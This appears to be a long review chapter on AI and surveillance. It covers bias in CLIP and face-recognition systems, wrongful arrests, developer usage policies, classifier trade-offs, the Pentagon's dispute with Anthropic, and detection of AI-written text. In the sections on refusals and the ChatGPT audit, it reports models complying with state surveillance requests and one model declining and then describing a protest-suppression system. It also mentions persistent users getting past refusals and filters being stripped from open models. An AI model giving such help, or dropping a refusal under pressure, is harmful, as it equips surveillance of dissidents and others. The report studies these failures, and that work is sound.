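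The cases contain some signs that AI has extended surveillance to less prominent people. The files on religious figures ranged from cardinals to a college instructor, and the "stability maintenance" report named private citizens. Neither proves this, because Chinese police also monitored ordinary petitioners before they had AI, and Anthropic has no earlier files for comparison. Lakana 360 is a stronger example because it collects data on nearly everyone in Mali with a phone, though the security service may still request dossiers only on its usual opponents.

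Klein was talking about state-backed spying of the kind in Anthropic's report, and his view fits the American camera searches less well. An officer who looks up a plate already has a suspect, but OS Investigate lets officers without one search for vehicles that behave in a certain way. The resulting list may include people who had no previous connection with the police.

Anthropic may also be more likely to notice surveillance of familiar kinds of victims. A request for a file on a Falun Gong teacher, written in the vocabulary of Chinese state security, is easy to recognise. A request to sort a list of tenants or employees by attitude could look like ordinary office work, so operations against new kinds of targets might be missing from the cases on which Klein based his view.

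## Who is harmed by bias and error, and which safeguards help?

Surveillance systems often make more mistakes about some groups than others. This bias can come from the model's training data, the categories a user types, the score at which the software raises an alert, or the choice of whom to watch.

### What models learn from captions

Several open versions of CLIP learned from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find nearly 200 million people in these images and label their apparent gender and ethnicity. They then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, and calculated how far each group's share of them differed from its share of the whole collection:

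Δ = (share of crime-captioned images / share of all images) − 1

Men appeared with these words 57% more than expected. The excess was 51% for Black people and 206% for people who looked Middle Eastern, which is about three times the expected number. White and East Asian people both appeared 22% less than expected. (The ethnic labels are rough. Two human checkers agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the software.)

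Caption counts also predict much of a trained model's gender bias. For more than 2,000 words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the researchers compared the share of women in pictures captioned with the word to how strongly CLIP associated the word with women. A linear relationship accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test pictures. The results for race were inconclusive because few pictures captioned with these words showed people who weren't White. The crime figures therefore show only what a model could have learned from the captions.

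### The labels a user types

OpenAI tested its CLIP model for this kind of association before LAION-400M existed. Agarwal and colleagues gave the model 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by race, gender and age, and had it choose one of 21 labels for each. Fourteen labels described men and women of seven racial groups, three were crime-related ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

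| FairFace group | Crime-related label | Non-human label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave 4.9% of all faces a non-human label, but Black faces received one far more often than faces of any other group. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. The last column adds the other two columns. Black, White and Indian faces have almost the same total, even though CLIP gave Black people non-human labels more than twice as often as White people, so an audit needs to report different kinds of offensive label separately.

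The crime column also fits poorly with the caption counts. Girrbach and colleagues cite OpenAI's test as agreeing with theirs, but in that test CLIP gave crime labels to White faces more often than to Black or Middle Eastern ones. OpenAI trained CLIP on its own image collection, which may contain different associations.

Young people fared worst, with CLIP giving a crime-related label to about 18% of people under 20 and a non-human label to about 14%. The researchers then added the label "child" and repeated the test.

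| Age | Crime-related or non-human label, original list | The same, with "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30 and over, by age group | 10.4% to 19.1% | 9.4% to 18.6% |

The original list had no good label for a toddler, and because CLIP always has to assign one, it often assigned an insult. Adding a suitable label nearly solved the problem for small children without any retraining, so choosing categories carefully is itself a safeguard, and a very easy one to apply. The new label did almost nothing for adults, though, because CLIP's associations had not changed. Leaving out "criminal" altogether would have been better, since a photograph of a face contains no evidence of a crime.

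### Bigger and better-balanced collections

Training on more images does not reliably help. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared 14 versions of CLIP, some trained on LAION-400M and others on a related collection of two billion images. They tested the models on photographs of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. The models chose from OpenAI's seven crime-related and non-human labels plus one harmless option, "human being". The table shows how often two of the model designs chose "criminal".

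| | Smaller model, 400 million images | Smaller model, 2 billion | Larger model, 400 million | Larger model, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |
| Black women | 81% | 8% | 21% | 41% |
| Latina women | 16% | 1% | 4% | 39% |
| White women | 9% | 1% | 2% | 23% |
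| Asian women | 11% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

More data reduced the problem in the smaller model and greatly increased it in the larger one. The paper's summary gives the increases for Black and Latino men as 65% and 69%, but these are percentage points, and the rate for Black men rose sixfold. The summary also reports that non-human labels became less common with more data, although they were already close to zero.

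The large increases for men partly reflect a switch from one insulting label to another, because the larger model had previously called most of these Black and Latino men "suspicious person". It rarely called them "human being" with either collection. The change for some women was more of a real deterioration. With more data, the share of White women whom the larger model called "human being" fell by 56 percentage points, and the share of Latina women fell by 41.

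All the results for larger models come from a single design, and Birhane and colleagues say that different labels or wording could easily reverse the findings. The study is good evidence that adding data does not fix bias, but weaker evidence that more data makes large models worse in general.

Developers can also change which images they train on. In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adjusted the training data so that men and women appeared equally often and words such as job titles were less tied to either. Further training on the balanced data worked well against a general preference for one gender, but less well against stereotyped associations. Balancing the data tended to make CLIP better at classifying images, but could make it worse at finding images that match a description. Police who search camera footage by description may therefore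 get less accurate results from a balanced model.

A related safeguard applies when developers delete the many near-copies in web collections to save computing power. Eric Slyman and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary deletion could make bias worse because it ignores who is in the pictures. Their method, FairDeDup, favours under-represented groups when selecting which copy to keep. Models trained on the result did better on fairness tests than those trained after ordinary deletion, and were about as accurate. The method mostly prevents deletion from adding bias and does little about the bias already in the collection.

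Newer vision-language models still have these problems. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested five of them for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone. The least biased scored 98 on a measure where 0 is ideal. They also found that an audit needs to ask each question in several wordings, so a developer who reports results from only one may mislead readers. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) found stereotypes about age, gender and race in how models judged health workers. Both audits measure associations, and neither shows how many people biased answers have harmed.

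### One threshold for everyone

A user can also accept every label that scores above some threshold. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress. At a threshold of 4%, the top labels were words such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Raising the threshold kept these labels out of the results but left the associations in the model.

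Thresholds matter most in dedicated face recognition, where the software reports a match if two pictures get a high enough similarity score. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US agency that tests these systems, explains that a system normally uses one threshold for everyone because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the picture. If the system gives higher scores to pairs of different East Asian women than to pairs of different European women, it produces more false matches among the East Asian women.

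NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that this can happen when the training data contain too few people from a group, even with good photographs. Poor lighting of dark skin is a separate problem, which mainly causes missed matches.

The size of the gap depends on the software. In one of NIST's examples, the false-alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was 19 times as high, and in a third the difference was at most threefold.

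Part of these gaps comes from the database that the software searched. If it contains *n* people of the same sex and region as the person in the picture, and each has a small chance *m* of matching falsely, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ ≈ nm

NIST's database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing by these numbers reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold and raises the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold. The estimate is rough, because some software doesn't search by making separate comparisons, but it suggests that West African women fared almost as badly as East Asian women.

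British police use face recognition to search more than 19 million custody photographs. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the software at the government's request. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports false-positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people at a lower threshold. In 10,000 searches per group for people who are not in the database, that would mean 4 false matches for white people, 400 for Asian people and 550 for black people. Among black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

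Police had already tried the obvious remedy, a higher threshold for matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained about getting fewer potential suspects and succeeded in having the change reversed. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, so the safeguard had a real drawback, but by having it reversed, police chose to put the burden on the people the software was most likely to misidentify.

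Better software can reduce both false and missed matches. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* found that the police database used version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available, and the vendor says later versions are much less biased. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to the AI Incident Database. However, a small test can miss a large difference between groups when false matches are rare.

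Publishing results by subgroup puts pressure on developers. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with under 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies had cut their errors on darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points.

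### From a false match to an arrest

ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 people in the United States whom police are known to have wrongly arrested after a false face match. One is Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* says he had never been to the city, and that police had run a grainy picture of the suspect through face recognition software.

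A wrongful arrest can do lasting damage even if prosecutors drop the case. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes a woman named Williams who had to borrow a stranger's phone to reach her family before she could get home. She lost her job because of the arrest and was still trying to recover five years later.

Dillon is white, but most of the others wrongfully arrested after false face recognition matches are Black, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The article also notes that the best algorithms' accuracy now differs very little between groups in official tests. The racial pattern in the arrests could come from biased software, from the people police choose to search for, or from whose photographs are in police databases. Fifteen cases are too few to separate these causes, especially when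 the number of searches police ran is unknown. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since a defendant may never learn that face recognition played a part.

Human review of each match is a weak safeguard, though police forces usually cite it to defend facial recognition. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, explains why in the presentation *Face Recognition*. Investigators often set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, such as eight, however low their scores. If the culprit is not in the database, all eight candidates are innocent, and the reviewer has to reject every one.

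People are poor at comparing strangers' faces. In a 2015 experiment that Grother cites, David White and colleagues asked people to find a target among the candidates that passport software returned. Participants made mistakes more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the software daily did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. Human review therefore helps more when the reviewer has specialist training, and a brief look by a busy detective probably adds little.

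Asking a witness to check a facial recognition match can compound an error. The ACLU of Minnesota points out that the software picks a candidate because he looks like the suspect, so he will probably resemble the suspect more than the others in a photo line-up do. A witness who chooses him appears to confirm the match, but both identifications depend on the same resemblance. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, Michael Oliver and Robert Williams after line-ups of this kind.

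A better safeguard uses evidence unrelated to the face. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and he later showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. A detective could have looked into his whereabouts before the arrest.

### Dialects, languages and second-language writers

Text classifiers also make more mistakes on some groups' writing than on others'. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers had learned from examples labelled by people who often misread the dialect. Labellers marked fewer of the tweets as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect the writer was probably using, so clearer instructions are a simple safeguard.

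Moderation errors can also differ between languages because a company uses automated tools for some languages and not others. The consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's moderation of posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021 and found that the company had enforced its rules too heavily on Arabic posts compared with Hebrew ones. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A more accurate Arabic classifier would have reduced wrongful removals, but hostile Hebrew posts would still have received less attention.

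In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software translated "good morning" in his Arabic post as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. Police released him after a few hours. Translation has since improved greatly, but an analyst who can't read the original still has no way to notice the remaining errors.

Some tools for detecting AI-written text have been unfair to people writing in a second language. These detectors often measure perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict:

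perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Someone with a limited English vocabulary tends to choose common words, which also gives a low score. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly marked 61% of them as AI-written, but almost none of a set of essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the foreign students' essays, the figure fell to about 12%.

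### What courts and regulators have changed

Discrimination law can force an agency to look for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by not doing enough to check whether its live face recognition was biased by race or sex. Testing does not guarantee that anyone outside the police will hear about a problem. The data protection regulator had not known about the bias before NPL's findings came out in December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, said police had used the software "without adequate safeguards".

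Rules about the evidence needed for an arrest address the harm more directly. According to the ACLU of Maryland, a 2024 settlement over Robert Williams's arrest bars Detroit police from arresting someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. The rule protects people regardless of which group the software misidentifies most.

The Kentucky case shows why such rules need enforcement. Osorio alleges that the police department's policy already treated a match as only a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective immunity from the lawsuit. The case has not reached a final judgment, but the prospect of personal liability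 gives officers a stronger reason to check a match than a department policy does.

Impact assessments have a weaker record because the agency that wants a system often decides how closely to examine it, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it exempted ELITE from extra safeguards.

### Accurate, unbiased and still harmful

When a system scans some groups more often than others, those groups get more of the false alerts, even if its error rates are the same for every group. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. The Federal Trade Commission said in its 2023 complaint that about 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. By these figures, a store in those other areas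 was six times as likely to have it, so equal accuracy for every customer would not have spread the false matches evenly. The Commission banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years.

A system can also treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Suppose it scans 10,000 people from each group, finds 90% of those on a watchlist, and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. If 100 people in the first group are on the list, the system produces 90 correct alerts and 99 wrong ones. If only 20 people in the second group are on it, the system produces 18 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones. The error rates are identical, but an alert is right 48% of the time for the first group and only 15% for the second. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that, except in special cases, risk scores face this kind of conflict whenever groups have different base rates.

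Some critics object to even trying to fix bias in surveillance. In a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that Black people had no reason to help build systems that would make it easier for the state to watch them. Fixing the errors can also help justify wider use. The British government published NPL's findings when it announced that it was expanding face recognition.

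The case for reducing bias is still strong where police will use the technology anyway. Cutting a black British woman's chance of a false match from 9.9% to 0.04% protects her, and refusing to fix the software would leave her at risk while the searches continued. But this argument applies only to harms caused by mistakes. Error-free face recognition would have prevented Dillon's arrest, which was based on a false match. The operator who used Claude to sort the WhatsApp messages of Uyghurs in Syria, however, would have found more people to pressure if Claude had made no errors.

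## What can model developers do to prevent misuse?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can try to stop misuse at several points. It can ban certain uses in its terms of service, train the model to refuse them, use software to block particular requests or answers, investigate and close suspicious accounts, and share what it learns with other companies.

### What the rules forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced new rules in November 2026. Anthropic's took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "track a person or their property without that person's consent". The ban covers location, movements, communications and associations, and applies to old records as well as live tracking. Customers also may not build or improve surveillance tools, which matters because the operators in Mali and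 Iran mostly wanted software.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". They also ban scoring people by their social behaviour and inferring their sensitive attributes. Researchers have used models to infer such attributes from Reddit comments.

Some rules depend on the user's purpose. Anthropic forbids customers to unmask pseudonymous people or compile dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". It exempts journalism, content moderation and tracking that people have agreed to, such as bank fraud checks. A reporter may therefore use Claude to find out who runs a network of fake accounts, but a security bureau may not use the same method to find a dissident.

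Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict identifying people in pictures. Anthropic bans tracking people with facial recognition and forbids customers to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. OpenAI bans face databases built without consent and "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". Neither of OpenAI's bans covers someone who uploads one holiday photograph and asks for a stranger's name, so only its general privacy rule would apply. A landlord who has a model log his tenants' overnight guests by their coats breaks both companies' rules against monitoring people, even without facial recognition. Rules on faces also make models less useful to blind users, who may only want to know which neighbour is at the door.

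Anthropic's policy on deceptive campaigns is more detailed than OpenAI's. It bans fake personas and news outlets that mislead people about who is speaking or "how widely a view is held". It also bans planting websites to influence the answers that search engines and AI systems give. OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation in general, along with "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference". Taken literally, that stops even an honest candidate from drafting a leaflet with ChatGPT. Anthropic's limits on political content used to be broader too. Its *Usage Policy Update* explained that the company was narrowing them to deceptive, disruptive or voter-targeting uses so that people could discuss and research politics.

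OpenAI and Anthropic set separate rules for police and intelligence agencies. OpenAI requires these agencies to get its approval. Anthropic bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate or arrest, but it may agree to different terms with a government if it thinks the safeguards are adequate.

### Refusals and ordinary-looking requests

A published usage policy will not stop a secret police force, so developers also train their models to decline requests that violate the policy. Anthropic reports that, in the Iranian cases, Claude refused the two units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but that its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software.

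Part of the explanation is that harmful and legitimate requests can look the same. A clinic or a tennis club might want much the same web interface that Claude built for Arman, the Iranian case-management system. Asking users what they intend helps only if they answer honestly. A model that refused every such request would be useless to many programmers.

Some requests were less ambiguous. Iranian operators used Claude to build, among other tools, a phishing page for national identity numbers and a program for finding the people behind messenger accounts. A Chinese state security bureau wrote a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state, which made its purpose clear. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the Chinese police and security cases. In one of them, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing intervened. Persistent users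 can also get around a refusal. The difficulty of guessing intent therefore explains only some of these failures, and others reflect safeguards that Anthropic could improve.

### An audit of ChatGPT

Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested how ChatGPT responds to plain-language requests for surveillance help. They wrote 55 direct requests and entered each one once on the public website, without logging in, in spring 2026. One of them read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantive help, such as working code or a system design. ChatGPT gave such help for 33 of the 55 requests (60%).

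| Kind of request | Requests | Answers with substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Several surveillance methods combined | 4 | 4 |
| Physical systems, such as camera networks | 7 | 6 |
| Surveillance code, profiling individuals, or inferring private facts | 26 | 17 |
| Disinformation and censorship | 11 | 4 |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 7 | 2 |

Eleven of the requests concerned disinformation and censorship. Without them, the figure for surveillance is 29 of 44, or 66%. ChatGPT seems to have been stricter about propaganda than surveillance, although the numbers are small. Hussain and Vincent suggest that surveillance requests often use neutral technical language, unlike the overtly harmful wording that safety systems are trained to catch.

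The 33 answers vary a lot in how worrying they are. ChatGPT designed a network of hidden microphones for an apartment, a request that is hard to interpret as innocent. It also wrote code that takes a list of phone numbers, looks up the owners' names and checks whether the numbers appear in leaked data. But it also planned a system that checks whether a company's drivers are tired or using their phones, which could prevent crashes. When one request asked for a tool to suppress protests, ChatGPT first declined and then described how such a system would work, though the quoted part of that description is general enough to appear in a newspaper.

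Hussain and Vincent developed the requests by trial and error to find out what kinds of harmful answer were possible, and they say the set is not representative, so the 60% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps people with surveillance. A different set could easily have produced 30% or 90%. They tested one product, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version the website was running, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. One person marked the answers, although the marks from two AI judges matched that person's on about 85% to 96% of the answers in the whole study, depending on the judge and its instructions.

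The audit also doesn't compare ChatGPT with a search engine. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information is already available in manuals and forums, but argue that ChatGPT adds something by collecting it, fitting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. They argue this would help an unskilled person or a poorly equipped state more than an experienced engineer. That seems plausible, but testing it would require giving the same task to people with and without ChatGPT.

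### Classifiers and rare events

Developers also run classifiers, separate programs that score a request or an answer and can block it. Anthropic says its products include such real-time safeguards. It lets some users apply for looser settings and names two programmes for this, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

Early filters blocked some harmless requests. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not draw "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat". Better classifiers make fewer such mistakes, but they have the same base-rate problem as crime cameras. Suppose a company receives ten million requests a day, and one in 10,000 belongs to a surveillance or influence operation. A classifier that catches 90% of those 1,000 requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will raise 900 correct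 alerts and about 50,000 false ones. Fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct, so blocking every flagged request would mostly affect innocent customers.

### Investigating the account

Investigators can learn more from an account's whole history than from one request. Let Lᵢ be how many times more likely request *i* is to come from a surveillance operation than from an ordinary customer. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, then

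odds after n requests = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

If one account in 10,000 belongs to an operation that misuses the model, and such an account is only twice as likely as any other to make each suspicious request, then after one request the chance that an account belongs to an operation is still about 0.02%. After ten requests it is 9%, and after fifteen it is 77%. Real evidence builds up more slowly, because a market researcher who asks for one table of usernames will probably ask for another. Still, the calculation shows why developers can find operations in which no single request looked alarming.

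Technical traces also help. Anthropic found a second group of accounts behind a Chinese monitoring operation because it shared infrastructure with the first. In two other Chinese cases, the users had connected through the same exit point of a commercial VPN.

When Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the user, slow or limit their access, or close the account. OpenAI lets users appeal. Anthropic banned the accounts in all the surveillance cases it published in September 2026. But a banned user can open another account, and Musser's estimates suggest that occasional bans barely raise the cost of a propaganda campaign.

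Companies can make it harder for removed users to return by telling each other what to look for. Anthropic has shared indicators, such as account names, websites and work habits, with other AI companies and with groups that track surveillance vendors. OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan operator after a user OpenAI had dealt with before became active again on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then removed the operator's account and built a detector based on its behavior.

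Developers can also check who their customers are, either in advance or after something looks wrong. Anderljung and Hazell suggest "know your customer" procedures like those banks use. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic has been able to ask users of its consumer plans for biometric data and government-issued identification since July 2026. This makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. But it may also discourage dissidents who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and it creates identity records that a hostile government would want. The change doesn't apply to business subscriptions, so it may not affect a surveillance contractor with a registered company.

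### Weighing misuse against use

Every safeguard that stops misuse also gets in the way of some legitimate work. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They argue that restricting what a model can do, or who can use it, is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

To compare measures, they divide misuse into a chain of steps. Somebody acquires the capability and uses it, the result reaches people and harms them, and others then respond. Others can intervene at several later steps of an influence operation. For example, a social network can delete fake accounts, or charge for accounts, before many people see the posts. Surveillance offers fewer such chances, because an intelligence service can read a person's messages without that person or any platform finding out. By this reasoning, developers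 should be stricter about surveillance than about propaganda. The audit suggests that ChatGPT was stricter about propaganda.

The third condition, a targeted way to intervene, is the hardest to meet for surveillance, because so many of the requests look like ordinary programming or data analysis. A filter is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the trouble it causes:

(1 − d) × M × H > L × C

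Here *M* is the number of harmful requests the filter blocks, *H* the average harm of each, *L* the number of legitimate requests it blocks, *C* the average cost of blocking each of those, and *d* the share of blocked misusers who get the same help elsewhere. The classifier in the earlier example blocks 900 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones a day. If each wrongly blocked request wastes a dollar of someone's time, the filter does more good than harm when the average misuse does more than $56 of harm. If 80% of the misusers go to another model, that threshold rises to $278. Helping to put a dissident in prison does far more harm than that, but helping to write a tweet that people ignore probably doesn't.

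### Moving to open-weight models

The share *d* depends on how good the alternatives are. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that some operators moved to open-source models when Claude's safeguards or the bans became too much trouble. Safeguards on open-source models can be easy to remove. Anderljung and Hazell point out that people could switch off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

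In Mali, Anthropic's ban on the consultant did not stop Lakana 360, because the finished system runs on other models. If Anthropic had caught him earlier, the platform might have taken longer to build or worked less well, since he evidently thought Claude was worth using for the engineering even though free models were available. Developers therefore have the most influence while someone is still building a surveillance system, particularly if it is complicated enough to need the strongest models. Once the system is running, much weaker models can handle the daily summarising and sorting of text.

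### When the customer is the government

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentionally using AI to cause harm, and concede that people will disagree about what counts. The disagreement is sharpest when the customer is a government that considers its plans lawful.

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic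 until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before.

By 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth had responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products, and forbidding defence contractors to do any business with it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records.

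In a statement against surveillance quoted by techyes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that powerful AI can combine "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. If he is right, a contract that permits every lawful use offers little protection, because collecting each piece of data may be legal and the harm comes from combining them.

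The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also mentioned an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software, but Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly defends the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor with control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. But he accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the Pentagon could treat the refusal as a threat to national security than about whether it had to keep buying Claude.

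OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists mass domestic surveillance as one of three uses OpenAI will not allow. After protests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first version "opportunistic and sloppy" and published added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The digital-rights group EFF objects that this wording applies only "consistent with applicable laws", so it could allow any surveillance the government considers legal. Neither company's prohibition on mass surveillance was written to protect people outside the United States.

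The courts have split, partly because the government used two different laws. In San Francisco, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views. A judge there blocked the measures in late March and set aside one designation on 27 August, writing of the government's evidence that "the record is slim". The federal appeals court in Washington, which reviews designations under a broader 2018 law, upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September.

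The majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk of anyone manipulating a product so that it fails, whatever their motive. Anthropic had said it has no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions. They also found that Hegseth had acted because of the refused contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at sabotage and deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

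Henderson's distinction seems the better one, because a saboteur hides what he has done, while the Pentagon could read Anthropic's restrictions before it signed. The majority's reasoning is also awkward for every safeguard that relies on training, since a developer's ability to make its model refuse can now itself count as a security risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The designation remains in force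 until the court acts.

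## Can AI-made content be recognised, labelled or watermarked?

A developer can't supervise a model that someone has downloaded, so the people who receive its output have to judge where it came from. They can look closely, run detection software, or check for a mark the generator left in the file.

### What people can tell

In a typical experiment, volunteers try to tell AI-made items from genuine ones. If half the items are AI-made, guessing is right 50% of the time. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance. Accuracy was clearly above 50% in only two of 24 results on text, but in all three results on voices.

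Ramos's summary is slightly too pessimistic because he based his margins of error on the number of judges. Two raters recognised 97% and 99% of AI-written application statements, but their results did not count as clearly better than chance because there were only two of them.

People who often write with chatbots can be very good at recognising AI-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) paired articles from American newspapers and magazines with AI-written articles under the same headlines. Four readers who rarely or never wrote with AI did little better than guessing. Five heavy users did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. The novices took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the heavy users knew which words the models overused. Such knowledge can go out of date. One of the five heavy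 users relied too much on signs of informality and caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a model OpenAI released during the study.

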